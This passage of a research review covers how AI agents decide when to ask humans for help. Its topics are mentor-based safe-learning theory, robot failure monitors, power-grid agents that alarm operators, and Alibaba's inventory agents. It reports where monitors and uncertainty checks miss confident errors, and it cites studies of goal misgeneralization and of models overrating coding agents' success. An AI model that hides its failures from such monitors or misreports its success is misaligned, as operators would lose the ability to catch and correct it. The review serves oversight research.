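|μ_t(x, π_m(x)) − μ_t(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

Suppose a mentor tells a car how to react to a pedestrian 10 metres ahead. If L is 0.02 per metre, following the same advice at 10.5 metres reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

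Plaut and colleagues proved that, even under these assumptions, any agent whose query rate falls to zero can have regret approaching 1 in the worst case. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action. The agent can't use an answer from one section to work out the safe action in another, so it has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked. With 1,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong guess adds about 0.025 percentage points of risk on average. But an agent that asks 100 times in a million steps will guess wrongly about 450,000 times, so catastrophe is almost certain.

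A guarantee therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn, such as "brake if the pedestrian is closer than some distance". For some families, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in a few places. Without local generalization, safety is still impossible for some simple families.

Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm assigns a weight to each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help occasionally at random, and also whenever it is considering an action that the mentor has not recommended in a similar enough situation. Learning from the answers limits how often the agent errs, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each error can be.

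The regret then shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of input dimensions. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, a million steps require about 100,000 queries if n is 1, and about 720,000 if n is 10. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee allows a robot that relies on one to ask for help at almost every step.

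### When actions can't be undone

The 2024 model covers only avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments where some actions permanently rule out others. In its simplest example, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent can't find out which is which by trying them, because it may never be able to go back and choose again.

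Most earlier theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or start again. Some of this work measures the agent's performance only from the state it has reached, so an agent stuck with low reward forever counts as doing as well as possible. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows their own path.

They proved that the agent's average shortfall per step and its query rate can both approach zero. The proof shows that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in every environment covered by the assumptions also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The number of queries over T steps now grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which gives about 32,000 queries in a million steps if n is 1 and 530,000 if n is 10.

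Unlike the CoinRun agent, this agent learns from the answers and needs the mentor less over time. But the mentor's policy must stay fixed. If a lasting shift changes the right action, the agent may treat a situation as familiar and follow outdated advice without asking.

The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which is hard. In CoinRun, for example, the agent's internal features may be much the same for a level with a moved coin as for a training level, even though the right action is different.

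A mentor may also be unavailable, for example because many agents are asking at once. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) let the agent abstain instead of asking for help, for a reward of 0. Following its existing policy earns at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. They proved that always acting at the first step can lead to an infinite expected loss if inputs can be extremely unfamiliar. If every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee good results, because acting is too risky and abstaining teaches the agent nothing. Their algorithm therefore acts only on inputs close enough to familiar ones. This works only where doing nothing is safe, which is often true for a robot arm above a table but not for a car in the fast lane.

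### Confident errors

An uncertainty threshold can miss errors because an agent can be wrong without being uncertain. Suppose a CoinRun agent asks for help when the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ p·ln p, is above 0.5. At a fork where both routes lead to the coin, it gives each route a probability of 50%, so the entropy is 0.69 and it asks unnecessarily. When it reaches a coin in the middle of the level, it gives running on a probability of 95% and jumping 5%. The entropy is 0.20, so it runs on without asking and misses the coin. A threshold of 0.15 would catch this error, but the agent would then also ask whenever it was 95% sure of a correct action.

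An agent that checks several versions of its policy can still fail to ask for help when it is wrong. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) ran a policy network 100 times at each step, switching off a random part of it each time. They added the average uncertainty of the runs to the disagreement between them. If all 100 runs give a high probability to the same wrong action, both numbers are low and the agent doesn't ask.

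The agent had to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, with help from a language model. On maps of a familiar size, help did not improve its results. On the largest maps, the agent averaged a reward of 0.79 alone, but only 0.71 with help from one of the language models. When the map size changed, the agent and a language model together reached 0.95, although language models playing alone scored close to zero on test maps. Mid-sized language models worked best with a high threshold, which kept out much of their bad advice. The right threshold therefore depends on the quality of the help as well as on the agent.

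Language models often have the same problem when they act as agents. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models placed pieces according to a human partner's descriptions. A rule that flagged placements with above-median uncertainty caught 57% to 68% of the wrong ones, but also flagged 41% to 48% of the correct ones. Flagging half at random would flag 50% of each.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models estimated the probability that coding agents had solved their tasks. For failed attempts, 62% of the estimates were at least 70%. Telling the reviewing model to look for faults reduced the share of such overconfident estimates from 72% to 45%.

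### Remedies

Agents can learn to ask better questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs for its task. Leading models succeeded 75% to 89% of the time with complete information, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. A smaller model asked for help more appropriately and completed more tasks, including in areas outside its training, after reinforcement learning that rewarded relevant questions and penalised unnecessary ones.

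An agent can also ask for help when its progress stalls. Muraleedharan and Anamika tested this in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. The arm succeeded in 100% of attempts, compared with 61% for an arm trained without help. It still asked occasionally after it had learned the task, so the 100% may partly reflect help during the attempts. Asking at random also reached 100%, with slightly fewer questions. In CoinRun, an agent that waits for progress to stall could ask too late, just as a supervisor who waits for a stall could step in too late.

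Some robot monitors combine several signals. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its actions are uncertain. It predicted 91% of failures, with fewer false alarms than a version that needed only one of these signals. But a monitor that requires both can miss errors the robot makes confidently, so the version that needs only one may be better where a failure could hurt someone.

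A monitor can also check what the robot does instead of the policy's confidence. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a system that checks for erratic movements and uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot's actions are solving the task. The second check could catch a robot that moves smoothly towards the wrong object. The system detects failures as they happen but does not predict them.

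*When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, also from 2026, uses a similar check to choose the kind of help.

The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) acts when one of its plans clearly fits the instruction and asks a question when several might. If none of its possible movements would work, it requests a physical correction and learns from it. It doesn't request a correction when its movements are noisy but would all succeed.

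A monitor can use a policy's internal features to detect failures if it learns from examples of failure. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), one such monitor caught 99% of failures in simulation, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. It typically raised the alarm 10 steps after the failure had begun. On a real robot at a stove, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. However, a change in the environment may cause failures unlike any in the monitor's training data.

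Training can also make an agent less likely to learn the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses an adversary that selects training levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve. In a maze game where cheese usually lay in one corner, agents trained this way learned to find the cheese even when it was elsewhere in only 1% of the available levels, while agents trained on randomly chosen levels did not. Someone still has to include a few levels that distinguish finding the cheese from going to the corner.

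An agent also needs a way to recover after an alarm. *Body and Soul* (2026) estimates that 43% of failures by the robot policies it examined involved a wrong decision, such as choosing the wrong object, and identifies this recovery as the bottleneck. It cites another 2026 study that predicted failures early but found that none of four automatic interventions reliably improved success. A human supervisor may do better, but only if the alarm comes early enough for them to understand the situation and act.

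## Power grid agents that alert a human operator

The experts that helped the CoinRun agent were programs that answered at once. A person in a power grid's control room needs time to work out what is wrong, so an agent has to ask for help well before it fails. From 2019 to 2023, the French grid operator RTE ran competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which agents controlled a simulated grid. In 2021, the agents also had to warn a human operator of upcoming failures.

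### Rerouting power

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage through lines that meet at substations. A line that carries too much power overheats and can sag dangerously close to the ground. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that operators can't send power from a particular power station to a chosen town, because physics determines how it spreads through the network. If a line disconnects, its power shifts to the remaining lines and may overload those too.

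Suppose a city needs 240 megawatts and has three identical supply lines, each carrying 80 megawatts with a limit of 100. If one fails, the other two must carry 120 each. In the competition, a line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects automatically, so the other two lines would soon disconnect as well, a cascading failure that would leave the city without power.

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by paying power stations to change their output, which is expensive. They can also switch connections inside a substation so that some of its lines no longer meet. This redirects power across the network and costs almost nothing, but the right switching action is hard to find. The grid in the 2021 competition had 36 substations and more than 70,000 possible switching actions.

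An agent can search these options much faster than a person. Even so, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), who describe the competition in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, expect operators to keep the final decision for the foreseeable future. A grid must be extremely reliable, and operators have practical knowledge of their network that is hard to put into a model. They also remain accountable for what happens. But people struggle with rare events too, as they did in the Texas power cuts of early 2021, so Marot and colleagues wanted an agent that does the routine work and alerts the operator when the agent is likely to fail.

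### The alarm and the attention budget

Each agent ran the grid for 24 simulated weeks, making a decision every five minutes. Demand and renewable output kept changing, and planned maintenance took lines out of service. About once a day, an "opponent" program also disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours, favouring heavily loaded ones. The agent could see the whole grid and simulate the immediate effect of an action, but couldn't see future attacks or demand. If any customers lost power, the week ended in a blackout.

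The agent could raise an alarm at any step and indicate which of three areas the trouble was in. Marot and colleagues judged that an operator would ideally have 35 minutes' warning. An alarm in the last ten minutes came too late for the operator to study the problem, and one raised an hour or more ahead was too vague to be useful.

To stop agents from raising alarms constantly, the designers gave the operator an attention budget, α:

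after an alarm: α falls by 1

after a step without an alarm: α rises by 1.5/288, up to a maximum of 3

There are 288 steps in a day, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day. An agent needs a budget of at least 1 to raise an alarm. If it uses up a full budget with three alarms in a row, it has to wait 16 hours before it can raise another.

The alarm score for a week that ended in a blackout was

S = 100 × [1 − ((m − 35)/25)²] × F

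where m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout. F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. The paper prints the formula without the square, but its results match the squared version in the code of Grid2Op, RTE's grid simulator. An agent scored 100 if it avoided a blackout and −200 if it had a blackout without a valid alarm. The final result gave the alarm score a weight of 30% and the cost of running the grid, including blackouts, a weight of 70%.

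In one simulated week in January, the two best agents, entered by the teams Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, both failed to prevent a blackout. On the third day, SupremaciaChina's agent used up its budget on an alarm, then made a long series of switches that took the grid far from its usual layout. The blackout came 75 minutes after the alarm, so the alarm was too early to count and the agent scored −200. Xd_silly's agent got through the same evening with four actions and failed only 95 minutes before the end of the week. It had saved enough of its budget to raise an alarm 20 minutes before the blackout. The timing was worth 1 − (−15/25)² = 0.64, but the agent named the wrong area, so it scored about 43.

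### How the leading agents decided to raise an alarm

| Team | When the agent raised an alarm | Operation score | Alarm score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | It found no sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overload | 59.8 | 51.9 | 57.5 |
| SupremaciaChina | Rules detected overloads or disconnected lines, or a trained model rated an alarm as at least 70% appropriate | 54.7 | 31.2 | 47.6 |
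| maze-rl | A search through possible futures found a critical situation ahead | 54.2 | 29.6 | 46.8 |

The winning agent checked whether it could solve an overload itself before treating it as an emergency. It raised 0.63 alarms a day, compared with 0.78 for SupremaciaChina's agent, and its budget was too low for another alarm 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for SupremaciaChina's.

Both agents completed 16 of the 24 weeks. In the eight weeks that ended in a blackout, Xd_silly's agent gave a valid warning five times and SupremaciaChina's four times. Most of the missed blackouts came too soon after an attack on a major line for a useful alarm. In two of the weeks with well-timed alarms, both agents had used up their alarm budget and would probably have raised another alarm if they could. Marot and colleagues think luck played a part in that timing.

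The agents were worse at identifying where the trouble was. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms received full credit for the area, although choosing one of three areas at random would be right about three times in nine. The agents may have named several areas in a single alarm, which earns no credit for location under Grid2Op's rules.

The agents also raised many alarms that were not followed by a blackout. Xd_silly's agent raised 0.63 alarms a day, which comes to about 83 over the roughly 132 days it kept the grid running, and it announced five blackouts in time. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, since the agent might have escaped a real danger, but an operator would have had to investigate all of them.

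The top five teams ranked in the same order for operation and for alarms. This is partly because an agent that avoids a blackout gets the full 100 alarm points without having to predict anything. The matching order might also suggest that the two skills are related.

A separate experiment by Marot and colleagues shows that an agent's remaining failures can become harder to predict as the agent improves. They attached the same alarm rule to an agent that never acted and to a capable one that simulated many actions. The rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for the passive agent, but in only 10 for the capable one. When they added a simulation of the opponent attacking each line, the counts rose to 21 and 13. The capable agent solved many of the problems that set off the rule, so these alarms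 wasted its alarm budget, and its remaining failures had more complicated causes.

### Nobody answered the alarms

The competition had no human operator. An alarm lowered the attention budget but did not affect the grid, and Grid2Op calculated the alarm score only once the week was over. An agent that raised a perfect alarm before a blackout received 100 alarm points, the same as if it had prevented the blackout.

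The results therefore show how well the agents predicted their own failures, but not whether operators would have prevented blackouts by acting on the warnings. If an operator had prevented a blackout after every valid warning, Xd_silly's agent would have completed 21 of the 24 weeks instead of 16. If the operator had succeeded half the time, it would have completed 18 or 19. To find out how much operators would help, researchers would need to have them supervise the same agent with and without alarms and count the blackouts.

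The modelled operator was also unrealistically patient. The budget was based on the idea that useful warnings build an operator's trust and useless ones damage it. In the competition, however, every alarm used the same amount of the budget, and the budget recovered at the same rate whether the last ten alarms had been right or wrong.

### Alerts in 2023 and grid agents since

In the 2023 competition, which used a grid of 118 substations, agents instead flagged individual lines whose sudden loss they might not be able to handle. Grid2Op includes a reward for training agents to do this, based on what happens in the hour after an attack.

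| | Blackout | No blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had flagged the line | +2 | −1 |
| Agent had not flagged the line | −10 | +1 |

If the chance of a blackout is p, flagging the line earns 3p − 1 on average and not flagging it earns 1 − 11p. Flagging is better when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. Near this threshold, six out of seven flags would be unnecessary. That may be sensible when a blackout is so harmful, but the reward doesn't account for the operator's limited attention. A flag carries no penalty if no attack hits the line, even though an operator would still see it.

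The company Artelys won with an agent that combined reinforcement learning with rules and conventional optimisation. According to its white paper, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), the runner-up was slightly better at operating the grid, with 61.9 points against 61.5, and much better at using renewable energy. Artelys' agent won because of its alerts, which scored 61.1 against 49.0.

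Artelys also tested the agent on a more realistic simulator than the one it had trained on. Its score, which did not include alerts in this test, fell by about 7%, from 66.2 to 61.7. After some retraining on the new simulator, it rose to 63.3, recovering about a third of the loss. No human helped the agent, so this is evidence about the robustness and adaptability of the agent alone.

Agents have continued to improve. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained an agent that plans by searching through sequences of actions. On a small grid of 14 substations, it kept the power on for an average of 98.4% of a 28-day test, compared with 91.8% for a strong earlier agent and 10.5% for one that did nothing. But this grid has only about 200 distinct switching actions, and the agent did not have to alert an operator. Artelys says that agents like its own still need,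 among other things, better interfaces for operators and tests on real networks before they can be used in a control room.

### Tests with control-room staff

Some AI tools have already reached control rooms. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested one called GridOptions at TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. The study was part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. GridOptions suggests ways to prevent overloads up to 24 hours ahead. It uses optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, and the human operator makes every decision.

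All eight senior operators who use the tool took part. They scored 90 out of 100 on a set of tasks, though some asked for help, and their trust in AI tools averaged 69. Three of them also gave the tool the lowest possible workload score and 92 out of 100 for usability. However, the researchers had chosen two of these three because they had done so well on the tasks.

Viebahn and colleagues point out that the tool never gave poor advice during the test, and that the results might differ in a more stressful situation. The study shows that operators can use the tool, but not whether they would notice its mistakes or could take over from a failing agent.

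An earlier study, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), came closer to measuring this. It recorded how quickly its only participant solved simulated grid problems with an AI assistant, how far the grid exceeded its limits, and how the participant's heart rate varied, which indicates mental effort.

AI4REALNET is building an assistant with alarm functions that predict when an agent will fail. In *AINETUS*, a February 2026 presentation, Bessa said that the project planned to bring its parts together at RTE in April and would run until March 2027. The project's progress report for the year to September 2025, on the European Union's research website, CORDIS, describes 12 test scenarios and 62 performance indicators, including measures of workload and trust, but gives no results from operators responding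 to alarms.

### Whether a watching operator can take over

Without direct tests, the best evidence comes from research on people who supervise other automated systems. Marot and colleagues cite a classic paper, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which argues that automation takes away the easy parts of a job and leaves the operator with the hardest parts, which are noticing that something has gone wrong and dealing with it. Operators then need more skill but get less practice. They also have to watch a system on which very little happens, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep this up for more than about half an hour.

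Alarms are meant to free the operator from constantly watching the grid, but they don't keep the operator familiar with it. If alarms came as often as they did from Xd_silly's agent, an operator working eight-hour shifts would get one about every five shifts. A valid warning of a blackout would come about once every 26 days of simulated operation, and much less often on a real grid, where blackouts are rare. The operator might then have 20 minutes to understand a network that the agent had already rearranged several times.

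Overreliance is another risk. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the engines caught most failures in either case, so the misses came from dividing attention. Grid operators have to divide their attention too. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), which draws on observations of operators at TenneT, describes them searching for information across many separate systems, under growing pressure.

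A medical study suggests that skills can also fade quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, looked at experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. If grid operators are affected in the same way, an agent that handles every ordinary overload would gradually make its supervisor less able to handle the unusual ones.

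Designers have tried to keep the operator involved. GridOptions shows several possible solutions with evidence for and against each, so that the operator has to compare them rather than accept a single recommendation. Koster proposes that the operator should also give the tool information, so that each can learn from the other.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the system by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them regular practice in a simulator. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a version of this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Partway through a flight simulation, they gave the job of watching the engines back to people for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, these people caught significantly more of its failures than those who hadn't been given the job back.

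## Stock ordering at Alibaba with and without human buyers

Unlike grid operators, the buyers who order stock from suppliers at Alibaba, China's largest e-commerce company, no longer have the final say for many products. They used to receive recommendations from algorithms and could ignore them. In *AI vs. Human Buyers*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe a new system in which a reinforcement learning agent's order is final. They report that the agents did better than the buyers, with additional benefits during COVID-19 lockdowns, when human judgment might have seemed most useful.

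### Two ways to model a supplier

For an agent that orders stock, the state includes how much of a product the retailer has, how fast it is selling and how much more is on its way. The action is the size of the next order. If the agent orders too little, the product sells out and customers go elsewhere, but if it orders too much, unsold stock ties up money and warehouse space.

The supplier also affects the result through the lead time, which is the time between an order and its delivery, and the fill rate, which is the share of the order that arrives. Both can change in a crisis and can depend on how much the retailer orders.

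Alibaba first tested its agents in Shanghai in April 2020 at Freshippo, its supermarket chain. The main comparison with human buyers ran from August 2020 to November 2021 at Tmall Mart, an online supermarket with more than 500 million monthly users. According to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, the researchers began with a single-agent algorithm, which used information such as page views and social media trends to decide what to order.

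They then moved to a multi-agent algorithm, which also models the supplier as a decision-maker that reacts to the retailer's orders. It draws on fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player repeatedly works out the best response to the other's past behavior. The model can then estimate how a large order will affect deliveries. For example, Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, says that an order twice the normal size during a lockdown might raise the lead time by 30% and lower the fill rate by 20%.

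### How larger orders led to more empty shelves

Larger orders normally mean fewer sell-outs. During the disruptions, however, products people managed had both larger orders and more sell-outs. Xin attributes this to large orders taking longer to arrive when every retailer wanted more stock.

Xin's figures illustrate how a larger order can cause a shortage followed by a surplus. Suppose a shop has 1,000 packs of toilet paper and sells 100 a day. A normal order of 1,000 packs would arrive in full after ten days, just as the shelf empties. A buyer who fears a shortage orders 2,000 instead. The delivery now takes 13 days and contains only 1,600 packs. The shelf is empty for three days, so the shop loses 300 sales, and then it has 16 days' worth of stock instead of ten.

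The buyer may take the empty shelf as a reason to order even more next time. This can produce the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in what customers buy lead to larger and larger changes in orders further up the supply chain. Liu and colleagues observed panic buying and the bullwhip effect among the human buyers during lockdowns. They say their algorithms can reduce both by detecting changes in the supplier's behaviour. In the toilet paper example, an agent that predicts the late delivery can calculate that the normal order leaves fewer empty shelves.

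Overall, Liu and colleagues report that the agents reduced both sell-outs and stock levels compared with human buyers. For products with daily sales of $10 million, they estimated that the single-agent algorithm could increase Alibaba's profit by $19 million a year (about 0.5% of annual sales) and the multi-agent one by $31 million (about 0.8%). The $12 million difference suggests that modelling the supplier is valuable, but an annual figure doesn't show how much of that value came from lockdowns.

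### Whether overriding was the problem

The comparison would be most convincing if Alibaba had randomly assigned similar products to buyers and agents. Chicago Booth does not report how the company assigned them, but the eventual division was far from random, since agents took over all the slow-moving products while buyers concentrated on the top sellers. Xin gives toilet paper as an example of a fast-moving product and a toilet brush as a slow-moving one.

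If the lockdown comparison had a similar split, it would exaggerate the buyers' mistakes. When a lockdown begins, shoppers may buy up all the toilet paper, but probably not all the toilet brushes. Even a perfect buyer of toilet paper would order more than usual and sell out more often than an agent that orders brushes. Large orders could still have lengthened the wait, but it would be hard to tell how many sell-outs those orders caused.

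Under the old system, buyers could see an algorithm's recommendation and override it, so the comparison was probably between agents acting alone and people who could override an algorithm. But the old algorithm may have been weaker than the new agents. If so, some of the agents' advantage came from better calculations and would have remained even if buyers could override them. To measure the effect of overrides, Alibaba would have to show buyers the new agents' recommendations and choose at random which ones they could change.

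A field experiment in ordinary store management gives some reason to doubt the overrides. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk listed by the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab, describes managers who could depart from an automatic ordering system. They constantly delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none. They seem to have followed their own habits about when to order, as well as correcting the system's occasional mistakes.

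Workload may have played a part at Alibaba too. A single Tmall buyer could be responsible for thousands of products, many of which rarely sold. Unlike an agent, a person can't reconsider every product with each order, especially when many suppliers run late at once. The buyers might have done better with fewer products. After the agents took over the slow-moving ones, the number of products per buyer fell by 70%.

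The timing also limits what the comparison shows about sudden shocks. China's first lockdowns came in early 2020, months before the main comparison began. The lockdowns during the comparison were still disruptive, but the first ones would have been a harder test, because the agents may since have gained some relevant data from suppliers' earlier behaviour.

### The orders that stayed with people

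Buyers still ordered the products that need frequent promotions and price changes, because these orders depend on plans made with marketing and other departments. Those plans involve other human decisions, including when to override pricing algorithms. Buyers also stayed in contact with suppliers, who may tell them things that aren't in the agent's data, such as that a factory will close next week.

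Xin adds that suppliers may find it "weird" to have no person to deal with. Alibaba therefore divided the work by product. People handled the orders where they had extra information and did not check the agents' orders one by one. This division avoids panicked overrides, but it may leave nobody to pass on a supplier's warning about a product that an agent manages.

### Inventory rules inside the policy

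The division by product has since changed. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single policy that, by October 2025, was ordering all the products Alibaba itself stocks and sells on Tmall, its main shopping platform for brands. The policy covered more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million product-warehouse combinations.

The 2020 system could not cover all products because it needed a separate model for each group of similar ones. Bestsellers must stay available, while avoiding excess stock matters more for products that rarely sell. These also produced too little data to learn from, and what the models learned from bestsellers did not transfer well to them. Each model needed its own training and adjustment, so Alibaba kept using simpler algorithms for much of its range, which forecast demand and then calculated an order.

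DeepStock uses two rules that inventory managers already knew. The first is the base-stock rule, which sets a target for total stock and orders only what is missing:

order = max{μ(I, x) − tot(I), 0}

Here I describes the stock in the warehouse and the stock on its way, and tot(I) is the sum of the two. The variable x contains information about the product, such as recent sales, the season, upcoming promotions and the supplier's usual lead time. The neural network μ uses all this to choose the target.

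Suppose the target is 500 packs of toilet paper, with 180 in the warehouse and 200 on the way. The policy orders 500 − 180 − 200 = 120. A buyer who looked only at the warehouse would order 320, including 200 packs that were already on the way. If demand weakens and the target falls to 350, the policy orders nothing, because 380 packs are already in the warehouse or on the way.

The other rule ties the target to demand. The network doesn't output the number 500 directly. It outputs weights, which the policy multiplies by measures of past and forecast sales. If the product sold 100 packs last week, the forecast for next week is 140, and the weights are 1.5 and 2.5, the target is 1.5 × 100 + 2.5 × 140 = 500. For a product that sells a hundred times as much, the same weights give a target of 50,000. This helps one policy to order both bestsellers and products that hardly sell. (Alibaba's version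 uses four measures of demand and a constant.)

The rules still allow the network to place unusual orders. It could learn to raise its target whenever the warehouse is full, which would cancel out the base-stock rule. But it starts training with a sensible way of ordering, so it doesn't have to learn by trial and error that a full warehouse usually needs no more stock.

Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, describes this approach as encoding human judgment instead of replacing it. People contribute that judgment before the policy places any orders. The base-stock rule applies to all orders at once, so a shock that affects every product can't overwhelm it as it can a buyer, who can consider only a few orders at a time. But the rule contains only what its designers knew. A buyer who hears that a factory has closed can ignore the 200 packs supposedly on their way, while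 the formula still subtracts them unless someone corrects the data or the network compensates.

Staff can also change what the policy optimizes while DeepStock is running, without choosing individual orders. They set business goals, such as how often a product should be available, and the system turns these into weights in the reward.

### What the rules added

The clearest test of the rules used past data. Xie and colleagues trained the same reinforcement learning algorithm with and without the rules on 50,000 product histories from July to September 2024, then tested both versions on 5,000 histories from February to April 2025. They measured the stockout rate (the share of days that end with the product sold out) and the turnover time (average stock divided by average daily sales).

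Without the rules, the stockout rate was 10.1 percentage points higher and the turnover time 6.1 days longer. In training, Alibaba counted one percentage point of stockouts about as heavily as two days of turnover time. By that measure, the rules improved this algorithm's results by the equivalent of about 26 days of turnover time.

The rules helped much less with a rival method that adjusts the policy directly to reduce its total loss in a simulation. The best version of that method used only the base-stock rule and gained about 1.4 days over the version with no rules. Human knowledge therefore helped most where the learning algorithm did badly without it. More tuning might also have narrowed the gap, since each version had only ten trials of about 24 hours each.

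DeepStock's results in actual use come from comparisons of varying quality.

| Period | Products | Compared with | Stockout rate | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | The other 90%, before and after the change | 0.83% lower | 9.5 days shorter |
| April 2025 | All imported products | A simulation of the previous algorithms | No clear difference | 1 day shorter |
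| April 2025 | 87% of domestic products | A simulation of the previous algorithms | No clear difference | 2 days shorter |
| July–August 2025 | All imported products | The same months in 2024 | Not noticeably worse | 20% shorter |

The analysis of the July 2024 pilot subtracted the change in the other products from the change in the pilot products, which removes influences that affected both equally. But Alibaba had picked the pilot products because they had serious problems and a lot of room for improvement. Such products often improve anyway when an unusually bad period ends, so 9.5 days probably overstates the policy's effect on an average product.

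The April 2025 comparison is more representative. It simulated what the previous algorithms would have ordered, using that month's actual delivery times. DeepStock's advantage ranged from 4 days for the fastest-selling domestic products to 0.6 days for the slowest-selling ones. In 2021, buyers still ordered the fast-selling products themselves, but the April comparison was only with earlier algorithms, so it doesn't show that DeepStock orders these products better than people did.

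The 20% fall has no such control. Xie and colleagues chose July and August because they have no major sales events, but acknowledge that many other things could have changed between the two years. Alibaba estimated a much smaller reduction from the April results, 350 million yuan out of an average stock of 5 billion, or 7%. Columbia Business School converts this to about $50 million less stock and a saving of $1.8 million a year in capital costs. DeepStock may have improved after April, but much of the 20% probably had other causes.

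None of these tests covers a crisis like the pandemic, and DeepStock may handle one less well than its predecessor. DeepStock's training simulator assumes that every order arrives in full after a fixed number of days. Xie and colleagues found that this simpler model allows better training overall, but they warn that the policy may not keep enough stock if lead times become highly random. The multi-agent system was designed for this problem and learned how suppliers respond to large orders.

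Alibaba aims to retrain the policy every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data. If demand changed permanently the day after a retraining, the next version would arrive about 45 days later, and half of its data would be from before the change. The policy can react sooner to changes in recent sales, which are part of its input, but only in ways it has already learned.

### When people and AI do better together

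Like Alibaba's buyers, people working with AI often add less than one might hope. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with a Hedges' g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If the better partner averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of −0.23 means the combination averages 67.7.

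Combining people with AI improved on both when people alone did better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI alone did better. Combinations also tended to lose performance in decision-making tasks and gain in content creation. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

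*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates the original analysis using AI agents that find new studies, extract their results and add them with little human involvement. Among experiments that also tested AI alone, human-AI combinations again did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). This confidence interval overlaps widely with the original one, so the update doesn't show that combinations have become worse.

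The better of the person and the AI is a demanding standard, because a company may not know in advance which will do better. A change in the environment can also reverse their ranking if it affects the AI more than the person. At Alibaba, the lockdowns seem to have affected the buyers more. *Confirmation bias* also cites a 2021 study that used examples unlike the AI's training data, where people might be expected to help. In that study, people and AI together did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks.

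People did help in a recent classroom experiment on stock ordering. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants played an inventory game based on real demand data. The automated help came from a standard inventory formula and a language model, with no reinforcement learning. The table shows average profit on a normalised scale.

| Who decided the order | Score |
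|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model, with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Person, with advice from both | 0.534 |
| Language model, with the formula's advice and a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |

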